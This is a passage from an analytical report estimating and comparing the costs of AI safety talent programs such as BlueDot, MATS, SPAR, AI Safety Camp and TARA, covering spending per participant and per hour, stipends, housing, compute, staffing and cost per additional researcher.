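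However, the $50 million funds all of Kairos, and most of its programs are separate from SPAR. Pathfinder funds university groups and now supports more than 100 organizers per semester. The Generator Residency trains people for work other than research, such as running organizations. Kairos also runs in-person workshops for about 30 people at a time, and expected to hold six between June and November 2026. Unlike SPAR, these workshops have venue costs.

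Some of the money is for work that has no participants. Kairos is building a database that helps organizations find people to hire, and it has a new team with a large initial budget for short-term projects. It also plans to open an incubator for new organizations in early 2027.

The grant is also hard to divide between programs by staff pay. Kairos had 12 employees when it announced the funding and wanted 18 by the end of 2026. If 18 employees cost an average of $170,000 each a year, they would use about $6 million over two years, or an eighth of the grant. Kairos will probably keep hiring, but much of the money seems likely to go to things other than its own salaries, and that share could differ greatly between programs.

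The illustrative budget of $505,000 per round would use about $2 million over four rounds, or 4 percent of the $50 million grant. If SPAR received 10 percent of the grant, it would have $2,500 per mentee, and at 20 percent it would have $5,000. Kairos hasn't published the real share. Until it does, adding up guesses for staff and computing costs gives a better estimate of SPAR's cost than assuming a share of the grant.

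## Facilitated online courses

BlueDot runs its courses on Zoom and pays no stipends, so most of the cost is staff and discussion leaders. In mid-2024 it expected to spend £550 (about $710) per student that year, down from £1,200 in 2023. It went on to teach more people than it had forecast. It doesn't seem to have published its spending, but judging by its pay rates and staff numbers, a place now probably costs $500 to $1,000. ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 online course that paid its students, cost more than $3,000 per person.

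### Who leads the discussions

Live discussions take up 12 of the 30 hours in BlueDot's current technical course, whether it runs over six days or six weeks.

The facilitators are paid experts. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Facilitator*, a copy of a BlueDot job advertisement, lists a rate of $250 per session, covering three hours of preparation and two of discussion. A facilitator who leads more than one group gets $150 per session for each extra group, because the preparation is mostly the same. Groups have six to ten people, and the technical course has six sessions.

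| Groups per facilitator | Pay per group | Per person, group of 6 | Group of 8 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $250 | $188 | $150 |
| 5 | $1,020 | $170 | $128 | $102 |

Adding a participant to a group that still has room does not increase this cost. Once all the groups are full, the next participant requires a new group, which costs $900 if an existing facilitator leads it and $1,500 if BlueDot has to find another facilitator.

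Groups rarely stay full because some people stop coming. BlueDot merges or disbands the smallest groups. This keeps the cost per person down, but it annoyed some participants and facilitators in 2024.

Software does some of the administrative work. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes an AI system that scores applications and a scheduling tool that forms the groups. Staff still made every admission decision, which meant reading over a thousand applications. They also handled by hand about 160 of the 1,052 requests to switch groups.

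### From £1,200 to £550

The two figures come from a document BlueDot Impact wrote for donors in mid-2024. The document also gives student numbers, so a reader can calculate the total spending behind each figure.

| Year | Students | Cost per student | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800 | £1,200 | £960,000 |
| 2024, forecast | 3,000 | £550 | £1,650,000 |

BlueDot expected to teach nearly four times as many students, 3,000 instead of 800, for 72 percent more money. The extra 2,200 students would cost £690,000, or about £314 each. If that was the marginal cost in both years, the fixed costs were about £710,000 a year, which is £886 per student with 800 students and £236 with 3,000.

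Real fixed costs probably rose in 2024 because BlueDot was starting to write its own course materials. If they did, an extra student cost less than £314.

Writing and revising the curriculum took more staff time than anything else on the March 2024 alignment course. Jones expected this work to take 70 to 80 percent less time for the next round, since five of the eight sessions would stay mostly the same. If the first version took £50,000 of staff time and each round had 400 students, the curriculum would cost £125 per student in the first round and about £30 in the second.

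Facilitator pay explains much less of the fall. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, from the website BlueDot used for its courses at the time, offers £1,180 for leading one group through a 12-week course and £9,640 for leading ten. In groups of eight, that is £148 per student for a facilitator with one group and £121 for a facilitator with ten. BlueDot was hiring Teaching Fellows to lead many groups each, but at these rates that would save only £27 per student of the £650 fall. Larger groups would save more, since going from six people to nine cuts the cost of a facilitator with one group by £66 per student.

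The fall also looks large because 2023 was an expensive year. The alignment course cost about £440 per student in 2022. In 2023 BlueDot added courses in AI governance and biosecurity and moved to London, so some of that year's £1,200 was probably setup costs. If so, the fall to £550 was partly a return towards the 2022 level.

### Did it happen?

BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, according to its *About us* page. Both figures are higher than those in the donor document. If BlueDot kept to its implied budget of £1.65 million, it spent about £470 per student in 2024.

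It is harder to check whether BlueDot kept to that budget. Before its amendment, Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant was £3,867,018 over two years. Half of that, for one year, is about £550 for each of the 3,500 students. This closely matches the budget, but it is weak evidence that BlueDot kept to it, because the funder may well have based the grant on BlueDot's own forecast, and the grant only began in August.

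In the donor document, BlueDot asked for several donations of $200,000 to $400,000, each to pay for one round of a course and train 400 students. That is $500 to $1,000 per student. The forecast of £550 ($710) is near the middle of that range, while the 2023 cost of about $1,540 is well above it. BlueDot also asked for $5 million in total for its 2024–2026 budget, which is $625 for each of the 8,000 students it expected in 2024 and 2025.

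All of these are plans, so they show only that BlueDot's numbers were consistent with each other. The company's accounts would be better evidence. The first set of accounts runs to June 30, 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*, so anyone using it would have to match a financial year ending in June with student numbers for calendar years.

Growth seems to have stalled after 2024. BlueDot forecast about 5,000 students for 2025 alone. Its yearly counts add up to 4,800 by the end of 2024, and its total in November 2026 was "10,000+", which leaves roughly 5,200 people over almost two years, or about 2,700 a year. The true number could be somewhat higher because BlueDot rounds down, but *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, an advertisement by the recruiter Jack & Jill, gives a similar recent rate of 3,000 a year, with an aim of more than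 10,000.

These counts include people who took the biosecurity course. A funder interested only in AI safety would have to exclude them and their share of the spending.

### What the $25.6 million pays for

The three-year grant that Good Ventures listed in 2025 works out to $8.55 million a year. At 2,700 students a year, that is about $3,170 each, more than four times the 2024 forecast. At 10,000 students a year, it would be $855 each.

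The $3,170 figure is an upper bound, because the grant is for general support and BlueDot now does much more than teach online. Teaching 2,700 students at $710 each would cost $1.9 million a year, or 22 percent of the grant.

Much of BlueDot Impact's other work is making grants, and it had awarded $12.6 million by November 2026. Its first 77 Rapid Grants totalled just over $50,000 and mostly paid for computing. Rapid Grants can now reach $20,000, and BlueDot also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who are changing careers, starting projects or working in the media. A $200,000 grant would pay for about 280 places on an online course.

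BlueDot has also moved into residential training. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco that covers flights, housing and food. If these costs match the $1,150 a week estimated earlier for MATS, each fellow would cost $9,200 before staff pay, as much as 13 online students cost. *Programs* also lists an all-expenses-paid week for people who might start an organization together.

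Some of BlueDot Impact's work has no students. In late 2025 it was recruiting entrepreneurs to build stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic.

It is unclear how much of this the grant pays for. BlueDot's total fundraising has grown from $35 million to $71 million since the grant, so other donors may be covering part of the new work or of the courses.

Staff numbers give a better estimate of what the courses cost now. Seven of the 20 people on BlueDot's team page work on courses. The table is based on the assumptions that each employee costs $170,000 a year, the figure used earlier for Kairos, and that the courses account for seven-sixteenths of the cost of the four leadership and operations staff.

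| Item | Cost per year | Per student, at 2,700 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven course staff | $1,190,000 | $440 |
| Share of leadership and operations | $300,000 | $110 |
| Facilitators, one group of eight each | $510,000 | $190 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$740** |

Advertising, software and offices would add to this, perhaps bringing it close to $1,000. In late 2025 BlueDot had only five staff, and the same method gives about $500 per student even if all five worked only on courses. So the cost has probably stayed near the 2024 forecast, but it may now be rising. BlueDot plans to grow to 50 people within a year, and any new course staff will raise the cost per student unless student numbers grow too.

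### Applicants, starters and completers

BlueDot's "students" or "people trained" could mean everyone it accepted, or only those who turned up. The difference is small at the start of a course. In March 2024, 93 percent of people with a confirmed place attended their first session. If the £550 is per confirmed place, the cost per person who started is about £590.

The cost per remaining participant grows as the course goes on. Attendance and project figures for two courses come from a review by BlueDot Impact. The table uses a cost of £550 per starter and treats the published percentages as shares of starters.

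| Who counts | March 2024 | Cost each | June 2024 | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 100% | £550 | 100% | £550 |
| Attended session 8 | 71% | £770 | 67% | £820 |
| Submitted a project | 36% | £1,530 | 50% | £1,100 |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 15% | £3,670 | 28% | £1,960 |

The June course cost slightly more per completer when completion is measured by attendance, but much less when it is measured by projects. BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase and gave them templates and weekly goals, which it thinks may have helped. It also added an extra session, which probably explains the lower attendance.

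The change since 2023 is even larger. Only 17 percent of participants in the February 2023 course submitted a project, so at that year's average cost of £1,200 per student, each submitted project cost about £7,100. By June 2024, the cost per project had fallen by about 84 percent, while the cost per student had fallen by 54 percent.

Neither measure matches BlueDot's own standard for finishing. In March 2024 it gave a certificate to anyone who attended almost all the discussion sessions, and to people who attended most of them and submitted a decent project. BlueDot has since moved projects into a separate sprint, so attendance at the last session is probably the best measure for today's course. According to Effective Altruism New Zealand, the sprint's mentors get $250 for each of four sessions, which adds $125 per participant in a group of eight.

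Whom a course admits also affects these costs. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 27 percent of PhD students produced a high-quality project, the highest rate of any career stage. A course of only PhD students would have cost about £2,040 per high-quality project, rather than £3,670, but it would have done little for people further from research.

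BlueDot also has to assess the applicants it turns down. A round with 1,000 applicants and 400 places at £550 each costs £220 per applicant, though this figure is of little use as a measure of training. BlueDot receives more than 100 applications a day, according to the recruiter's advertisement. If one employee on $170,000 did nothing but read them, that would add about $60 to the cost of training each of 2,700 students.

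Charging a fee would recover some of the cost and might put off people who are unlikely to finish. BlueDot considered charging one in 2024. The most that applicants said they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several strong candidates, especially students and civil servants, said a fee would stop them from taking part. BlueDot kept the course free. A refundable deposit like TARA's might have some of the same benefit, though it could also be awkward for people in countries where transferring money is difficult.

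### University groups

In 2024, about 100 student groups were running their own versions of BlueDot Impact's courses. BlueDot lets anyone use its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's own.

A group with a free room and volunteer facilitators may have almost no expenses except snacks. At $5 per person per meeting, snacks for eight meetings would cost $40 per student, or $1,200 for a group of 30.

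The unpaid work is worth much more than that. BlueDot found that local organizers spend hundreds of hours on tasks that software could do. If they spend 200 hours, and four facilitators each work five hours a week for eight weeks, the total is 360 hours for 30 students. That work is worth $300 per student at $25 an hour, or $600 at the $50 an hour that BlueDot pays its facilitators.

A local course is cheap for donors, but it may use about as many resources per student as BlueDot does. It uses the curriculum BlueDot has already paid for, but the organizing work is spread over far fewer students. BlueDot planned to open its course platform to local groups in 2025, which would have removed some of that work. As of 2026, the platform's code is public, but groups have to set up and run the software themselves.

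AI Safety Collab gives local groups templates, facilitator training and marketing help for an eight-week course, whose governance track uses BlueDot's curriculum. It reports a completion rate of 63 percent in earlier rounds, close to the 67 percent of BlueDot's June 2024 participants who attended session 8. The two programs may define completion differently, but this comparison gives no sign that paying facilitators makes participants much more likely to finish.

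Student groups can also be expensive. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis for the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, models an intensive group at a top university with a budget of $350,000, which would pay for nearly 500 places at BlueDot. Such a group does much more than run a reading course, so donors who hear that university groups are almost free need to know which kind is meant.

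### What a stipend adds

In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, an online course in machine learning and safety, mainly for undergraduates. The center expected students to work 30 to 40 hours a week and offered them $4,500 for nine weeks, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Woodside, who managed the program, reports that it admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants. Of those admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

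The Center's later analysis gives a budget of $330,000, with only $4,800 of it fixed.

| Who counts | Number | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 450 | $730 |
| Starters | 104 | $3,170 |
| Graduates | 63 | $5,240 |

Stipends for the 63 graduates would have totaled $252,000 to $283,500, depending on how many did the project, or roughly 76 to 86 percent of the budget. The remainder is $450 to $750 per person who started the course. This is about the same as the cost of a place at BlueDot, for around ten times as many hours of study.

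This probably understates the cost of running the course. Woodside spent at least 30 hours a week on it, and a separate grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first half of that work. But students who left early may have received part of the stipend, in which case even less of the $330,000 was spent on teaching.

The high dropout rate also made the program look cheaper per starter. If all 104 students had finished and earned the stipend, the program would have cost about $4,800 per starter, 50 percent more than it did. But the cost per graduate would have fallen slightly, because the cost of teaching would have been spread over more people.

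Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken the course without the stipend. If that was true of 32 of the 63, the Center paid $7,900 to $8,900 in stipends for each extra graduate, since it also paid the other 31. Five graduates said the stipend was their main reason for joining. Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, at least two of whom seemed to have enrolled just for the money. Woodside still thought the stipend was clearly justified, because some good students could not have given up a summer's income without it.

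That argument is much weaker for a course like BlueDot's. At the same hourly rate, a stipend for 30 hours would be $375 to $500, which would raise the cost of a $710 place by more than half and add at least $1 million a year for 2,700 students. Few people have to give up paid work to study for five hours a week, so most of that money would probably go to people who would have taken the course anyway.

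## Why the costs differ: housing, stipends, compute, staff and hours

A place at MATS costs about 55 times as much as a place on BlueDot's online course, but only about 3.5 times as much per hour. Housing, stipends, compute and staff each account for very roughly a quarter of the cost gap between MATS and a remote project program.

| Program | Year | Cost per participant | Measure | Main costs left out |
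|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2026 | $40,800 | Marginal, forecast | Most permanent staff, extensions |
| ERA | 2025 | $35,000–$53,000 | Grant money, assumed headcount | Any other funding |
| LASR Labs | 2024 | $14,400–$19,200 | Grant money, estimated headcount | Housing, some staff and office costs |
| ARENA | 2025–26 | $12,350 | Grant money from one funder | Possibly part of the office |
| ML4Good | 2025 | $2,000–$2,300 | Grant money, assumed number of camps | Most travel |
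| AI Safety Camp | 2025 | $980 | Average, ex post | Most of the project leads' time |
| BlueDot | 2026 | $740 | Average, estimated from staff numbers | Advertising, software, offices |
| TARA | 2025 | $590 | Average, ex post | Rooms, organizers' pay |
| SPAR | 2025 | $310 | Average staff cost, estimated | Computing, software, mentors' time |

Only AI Safety Camp and TARA have reported their actual spending. SPAR's figure is the least reliable because it depends on a guess about how three employees divided their time. MATS's figure is a marginal cost, and its full cost per participant is probably above $50,000.

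### Cost per program hour

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows commit 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours. Dividing $40,800 by 480 gives $85 an hour.

TARA ran from 9:30 to 5:00 on 14 Saturdays, or 105 hours including breaks. Participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the three project weeks, which adds about 38 hours. Spread over the total of about 140 hours, A$899 is A$6.40 an hour, or US$4.20.

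Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives ten hours a week. SPAR lets mentees choose anything from 5 to 20 hours a week, according to its *Research program for AI risks*, and the table uses ten. The ML4Good figure is based on nine eight-hour days.

| Program | Hours | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks × 40 = 480 | $85 |
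| ARENA | 5 weeks × 40 = 200 | $62 |
| ML4Good | 9 days × 8 = 72 | $28–$32 |
| BlueDot | 30 | $25 |
| AI Safety Camp | 14 weeks × 10 = 140 | $7.00 |
| TARA | 105 + 38, or about 140 | $4.20 |
| SPAR | 13 weeks × 10 = 130 | $2.40 |

MATS costs 69 times as much as TARA per person and 20 times as much per hour. If TARA had paid for its rooms and organizers, MATS would cost just under eight times as much per hour. ARENA's hourly cost is fairly close to that of MATS, although ARENA costs less than a third as much per person.

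BlueDot looks much less cheap per hour. It has to recruit, assess and schedule each student for only 30 hours of study, while AI Safety Camp spreads similar work over 140 hours. BlueDot also pays an expert to lead two of every five hours.

The estimate of 480 hours for MATS may be too low. A fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort reports in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some hours at weekends. At 60 hours a week, the cost would fall to $57 an hour. This is one person's impression of the cohort, but it is consistent with the support MATS pays for. Meals are delivered to the office, and staff handle problems such as leaks and requests for different monitors, which leaves fellows more time for research.

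An hourly figure also counts an hour of reading the same as an hour with a senior researcher. In winter 2023–24, MATS scholars reported a median of two hours a week of communication with their mentors, and a mean of three, which would be 24 to 36 hours over 12 weeks. A BlueDot student gets 12 hours with a facilitator but shares them with about seven other people, which is 1.5 hours each. MATS costs $1,100 to $1,700 per hour of expert attention, and BlueDot about $490. MATS mentors may also see several scholars at once, so the difference could be larger.

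### The gap between MATS and AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is the best remote program to compare with MATS because its organizers published their spending by category. The MATS column below includes the summer 2026 package and a share of permanent staff costs.

| Item | MATS | AI Safety Camp | Difference | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, meals, travel | $13,800 | $0 | $13,800 | 27% |
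| Stipend | $15,000 | $400 | $14,600 | 29% |
| Compute, if fully used | $12,000 | About $0 | $12,000 | 23% |
| Staff | $11,300 | $570 | $10,700 | 21% |
| **Total** | **$52,100** | **$970** | **$51,100** | **100%** |

The camp's total omits about $15 per person for software and reimbursements. For MATS, subtracting the stipend and the full compute budget from Kidd's $40,800 leaves $13,800. If fellows used less than the full compute budget, either housing cost more or Kidd's quote was a little high.

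No single cut would make a residential fellowship as cheap as a remote program. MATS would still cost about $38,000 per participant without housing, meals or travel, and about $23,000 if the stipend were also removed.

### Housing and meals

The median rent for a new studio tenancy in Berkeley was $1,950 a month in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Berkeley Rent Board's *2025 Market Medians Report* (2026). The board is checking some of that report's data for errors (*Data & Reports*). A commercial estimate, RentCafe's *Berkeley, CA Rental Market Trends* (2026), puts the average studio higher, at $2,653. Zumper lists an average of $1,425 for a room.

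At these rents, 12 weeks in an ordinary tenancy costs about $3,900 for a room and $5,400 to $7,300 for a studio. A program that needs furnished places for three months usually pays more, and may also pay for them when they are empty between cohorts.

Meals are easier to price. The winter 2026 fellow had $25 for each lunch and each dinner, and MATS provides both on weekdays, so 12 weeks of meals cost up to $3,000. After meals and $1,000 for travel, $9,800 of the $13,800 is left for housing and extra staff time. That would cover a room at more than twice the ordinary rent, or a studio at a third above RentCafe's average. Both rents seem plausible for a short let.

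Rents appear to be slightly lower in London than in Berkeley. London's average was £2,271 a month in November 2025 (about $2,950 at $1.30 to the pound), according to Property118's *Rent growth slows in November as house price inflation also eases*. RentCafe's average for all Berkeley apartments is $3,403. The difference over 12 weeks is about $1,250, or 3 percent of the cost of a MATS place. The two averages cover different mixes of homes, so London may not be cheaper for short lets.

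Office space adds to the cost in both cities. MATS's occupancy costs for 2024 were under $2,000 per fellow even if they covered only one cohort of 60, but some venue costs were probably recorded elsewhere. For LASR Labs, the earlier estimate for a share of the London office was £3,200 (about $4,200) per participant.

Remote programs avoid housing costs because participants work from homes they already pay for. An in-person fellow who keeps an apartment at home has two homes during the program, and donors pay for the second. A fellow who gives up a lease or finds a subtenant saves rent, so part of what donors spend on housing is a financial benefit to that fellow.

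### Stipends

MATS will pay $1,600 a week in winter 2027, or $19,200 in all. Its advertised rate of $6,400 a month is therefore for a four-week month. The earlier comparison of packages used calendar months, which gave a total of only $17,700. At the corrected rate, MATS will pay slightly more than LASR Labs, which will pay about $1,500 a week.

The summer 2026 stipend was about $31 for each of the 480 hours, compared with about $7 an hour for an AI Safety Camp team member who received $1,000. Most camp participants received no money. The camp can offer little or no pay because people can fit ten hours a week around a job or a degree. Very few people could work full-time in Berkeley for three months on so little.

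### Compute

Compute is the fastest-growing cost. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for it in early 2026. By winter 2027, the ceiling on technical tracks will be $4,000 a week, four times as much, assuming a four-week month again. The weekly stipend will have risen 28 percent since the summer 2026 cohort.

That makes the technical ceiling $48,000 for the whole program, rather than the $44,300 given earlier. Few fellows will need all of it. The winter 2026 fellow and a teammate requested $3,000 beyond their normal budgets, which would bring each to $13,500 if they spent everything. But a few fellows in that cohort spent more than $40,000 on reinforcement learning experiments, so the new ceiling would matter to them.

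The same fellow describes why usage grows. At first, the fellow ran experiments overnight on two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Later, the fellow used 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two for eight hours. Both take 16 GPU-hours, so each experiment costs the same, but someone who gets results in half an hour can run more experiments in a day.

If a suitable GPU rents for $3 an hour, each experiment costs $48. One experiment a night for five nights then costs $240, and six a day for five days cost $1,440. At that price, the old budget of $1,000 a week would keep two GPUs running day and night, and the new ceiling of $4,000 would keep eight. The fellow also recommends paying about 1.5 times the price of a basic GPU rental for a service that takes less time to set up.

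AI coding tools probably push in the same direction, because they have made code cheap to write while the extra experiments are still expensive to run. The fellow had a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription and usually ran two copies at once on separate experiments. Three months of that subscription cost $600, or 5 percent of a $12,000 compute budget.

MATS now advertises a dedicated compute job, *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, to track each scholar's spending and review special requests. MATS sets no compute cap in advance for its longer residency.

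Reading courses, campaigns and most theoretical work need no compute. Taught exercises need very little, and TARA budgeted just under $100 per person for it. AI Safety Camp's final accounts for edition 10, on Manifund, list $1,000 for software subscriptions and nothing for compute, although many of its projects were technical. Some teams presumably used free tools or paid for compute themselves.

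Moving a project online doesn't reduce the compute it needs. SPAR lets projects apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute and model access. A team of four that received the full amount would get $7,500 per mentee, more than 20 times SPAR's estimated staff cost. If all of its roughly 130 spring 2026 projects received the maximum, SPAR would spend $3.9 million. That is very unlikely, but SPAR's low cost per participant depends on most projects needing little compute or getting it elsewhere.

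### Staff

MATS has far fewer participants per employee than online programs do. The table converts part-time work to full-time equivalents and prices each full-time job at $170,000 a year.

| Program | Participants per full-time job per year | Staff cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 15 | $11,300 |
| AI Safety Camp | 150 | $1,100 |
| BlueDot | 310 | $550 |
| SPAR, 2025 | 400 | $430 |

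The MATS ratio comes from its Manifund page, which lists eight full-time staff and two cohorts of 60 a year. The ratio is old, but the resulting cost falls within the $8,000 to $21,000 that MATS's 2024 accounts suggest. AI Safety Camp actually spent $570 per participant, because its organizers accept about half the salary assumed here.

Research managers at MATS meet most fellows and mentors every week, so their work grows with each new fellow. SPAR and AI Safety Camp leave most of that attention to mentors and project leads. These two programs therefore save on staff partly by relying on people who work for little or nothing instead of paid managers.

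SPAR's ratio is likely to fall as Kairos adds staff. Under the illustrative budget used earlier, there would be 200 participants a year for each full-time job.

### Time that programs don't pay for

Mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort would have spent about 1,900 hours communicating with 63 scholars, assuming three hours per scholar each week for ten weeks. That is roughly a year of full-time work for one senior researcher. The total excludes time spent choosing scholars and reading their drafts, but it counts some joint meetings more than once. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 74 percent would otherwise have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing.

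SPAR expects most mentors to give 2 to 12 hours a week, depending on how many mentees they take. Over 14 weeks, a mentor with four mentees would spend 7 to 42 hours on each, compared with an estimated 24 to 36 hours for each MATS fellow. SPAR therefore spends much less money per participant than MATS but may use nearly as much mentor time.

Counting mentors' time narrows the gap considerably. If a senior researcher's hour is worth $200, 30 hours add $6,000 to the cost of a MATS place, for a total of $46,800. At the same rate, about 25 hours raise SPAR's cost from $310 to about $5,200. MATS then costs nine times as much as SPAR instead of about 130 times. Many SPAR mentors are less senior, though, and if SPAR mentors' time is valued at $50 an hour, MATS costs about 30 times as much.

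Applicants also spend time, including those who don't get a place. MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 program, and its mentors generally set demanding questions and tasks. If each application took ten hours, applicants together spent nearly 70 hours for every place filled. Even if each took only two hours, SPAR's 6,000 applications for about 500 places would take 24 hours per place.

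Lost wages vary much more from person to person. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 21 percent of scholars said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside AI safety. Others would have taken classes or done similar research without a mentor, and almost half were students. Participants give up much less paid work in a fellowship that recruits mostly students than in one that recruits engineers, even if donors pay the same for both.

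Visa rules can exclude people. MATS provides J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors, but gives no visa support for London. Fellows who need a J-1 can't attend part-time in the United States, so those who want to keep working part-time would have to take part remotely or from the UK. Moving temporarily is also harder for people with a partner or children. MATS's longer residency offers up to $25,000 for relocation, including costs for a partner and dependent children. Remote programs and local Saturday courses avoid nearly all of these restrictions and costs.

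### An engineer's choice

An engineer who earns $150,000 a year, slightly above the top of Kairos's basic salary range for generalists, could take 12 weeks of unpaid leave for MATS or attend a Saturday course like TARA. The engineer could also do SPAR for 20 hours a week over 13 weeks if the employer agrees to half-time work at half pay.

The overall cost in the table is donor spending plus lost wages and unpaid mentoring, minus the stipend. Subtracting the stipend avoids counting the same money twice, because the stipend replaces part of the engineer's wages. The MATS column uses the full cost and the summer 2026 stipend. The TARA column includes pay for everyone and room costs.

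| | MATS | SPAR, half-time | Saturday course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor spending | $52,100 | $310 | $1,570 |
| Lost wages | $34,600 | $18,750 | $0 |
| Unpaid mentoring | $6,000 | $4,900 | $0 |
| Minus stipend | −$15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Overall cost** | **$77,700** | **$24,000** | **$1,570** |
| Engineer's loss of income | $19,600 | $18,750 | $0 |

SPAR costs donors the least, at a fifth of the cost of the Saturday course. Its total cost is about 15 times that of the Saturday course, almost entirely because the engineer gives up half their salary for three months. The Saturday course takes about 140 hours of free time. Valuing those hours at half the engineer's wage, or $36 each, adds about $5,000 to the course's cost, which is still far lower than SPAR's.

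The engineer loses almost as much income at SPAR as at MATS, which also provides housing and weekday meals. MATS may therefore be the better deal for the engineer, even though it costs donors $52,100. At the winter 2027 stipend, the loss at MATS would fall to $15,400, less than at SPAR. But an engineer who has to resign to attend MATS risks losing another $12,500 for each month spent looking for a new job afterwards.

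The gap is much smaller if the engineer does SPAR for ten hours a week in the evenings and keeps the full salary. With free time again valued at $36 an hour, SPAR costs about $9,900 overall and the Saturday course about $6,600. If the mentor's time is valued at $50 an hour instead of $200, SPAR costs about $6,200, slightly less than the Saturday course.

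## Whether cheaper formats produce researchers at lower cost

Going by published outcomes, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's online course each add a researcher to the field for about $12,500. MATS spends about $65,000 per fellow who goes on to work in AI safety, and its cost per added researcher is higher if some of those fellows would have entered the field anyway. Most errors in the data would not be large enough to erase the cheaper formats' advantage. SPAR's advantage is less certain and could almost disappear if its mentors' time is counted as a cost. All of these results also depend on guesses about what alumni would have done otherwise.

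### From participants to additional researchers

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant ÷ (placement rate × attributable share)

The placement rate is the share of participants who work in AI safety at a stated time after the program. The attributable share is the fraction of those people who, without the program, would not have entered the field or would have entered it later.

Suppose a bootcamp spends $200,000 on 20 people, or $10,000 each. Two years later, ten of them work in AI safety, and two of the ten would be doing something else if they had never attended. The placement rate is 50 percent and the attributable share is 20 percent, so each additional researcher costs $100,000. An organizer who ignored the attributable share would calculate a cost of $20,000 each.

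Anyone with a list of alumni can estimate a placement rate from public profiles. Estimating the share of placements attributable to the training requires a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, or somebody's judgment. All estimates so far have relied on judgment.

### Arb's study of AI Safety Camp

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp's organizers commissioned it from Arb Research, a research consultancy whose co-founder, Gavin Leech, is a camp alumnus. The assessment names Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produces. These ties are a reason for some caution, although the assessment also includes estimates that are unfavorable to the camp.

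Arb surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. Four people said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (Arb says five elsewhere in the study). Another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6 percent.

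Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, Arb also looked up 101 participants from editions 4 to 6, all of which ran online. Not counting the camp project and any follow-up work, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. One of them, Fabien Roger, went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

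In terms of the formula, the placement rate was 21 percent and the attributable share was 8 out of 21, or 38 percent.

Arb estimated that 5 to 10 percent of future participants would become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, and gave that range a 70 percent probability. It then assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget between $60,000 and $300,000.

| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher at 10% | At 5% |
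|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The study's headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from the two middle results.

Arb compared the camp with Long-Term Future Fund grants that support people while they build up their skills, which average $53,000 a year. It concluded that the camp compares well even on the generous assumption that every such grant creates a researcher. But a six-month grant at that rate costs about $26,500, which is within the camp's range. The comparison depends on how many grant recipients would have become researchers anyway, which Arb didn't estimate.

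### The same sum with edition 10's spending

Arb's highest estimate divides the large budget by too few participants, since the organizers had planned about 165 places for that money. Edition 10 actually cost $189,000 for 192 participants.

| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | New researchers | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, counting non-respondents as zero | 3 | $61,000 |
| 5% | Low end of Arb's range | 10 | $20,000 |
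| 7.9% | Plausible career changes | 15 | $12,400 |
| 10% | High end of Arb's range | 19 | $9,800 |
| 20.8% | Everyone who newly published | 40 | $4,700 |

Using actual spending narrows Arb's range to about $10,000 to $20,000. But the conversion rate is still uncertain, partly because the sample is only 101 people, 8 of whom converted. Chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 percent, which would put the cost per researcher at $24,000, to about 15 percent, which would put it at $6,600.

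A more serious problem is that the rate and the cost come from different versions of the camp. The editions that Arb tracked had about 34 people each, while edition 10 was nearly six times as large and relied on less experienced project leads. The old format also cost more, roughly $3,800 per participant in 2021. Dividing that by the 7.9 percent rate gives $48,000 per new researcher. The $12,400 figure is right only if the share of participants who became researchers did not fall as the camp grew.

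Publications are also an imperfect measure of who went on to a career in the field, since they miss people who took policy jobs and never published but include students who published once and left. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed it.

### Outcomes for the other formats

| Program | Published outcome | Main weakness |
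|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety | Doesn't subtract people already in the field |
| BlueDot, January 2022 | From 5% in AI safety to 37% two years later | One early course |
| ARENA 4.0 | 4 of 33 hired, 24 more seeking roles | Measured as the course ended |
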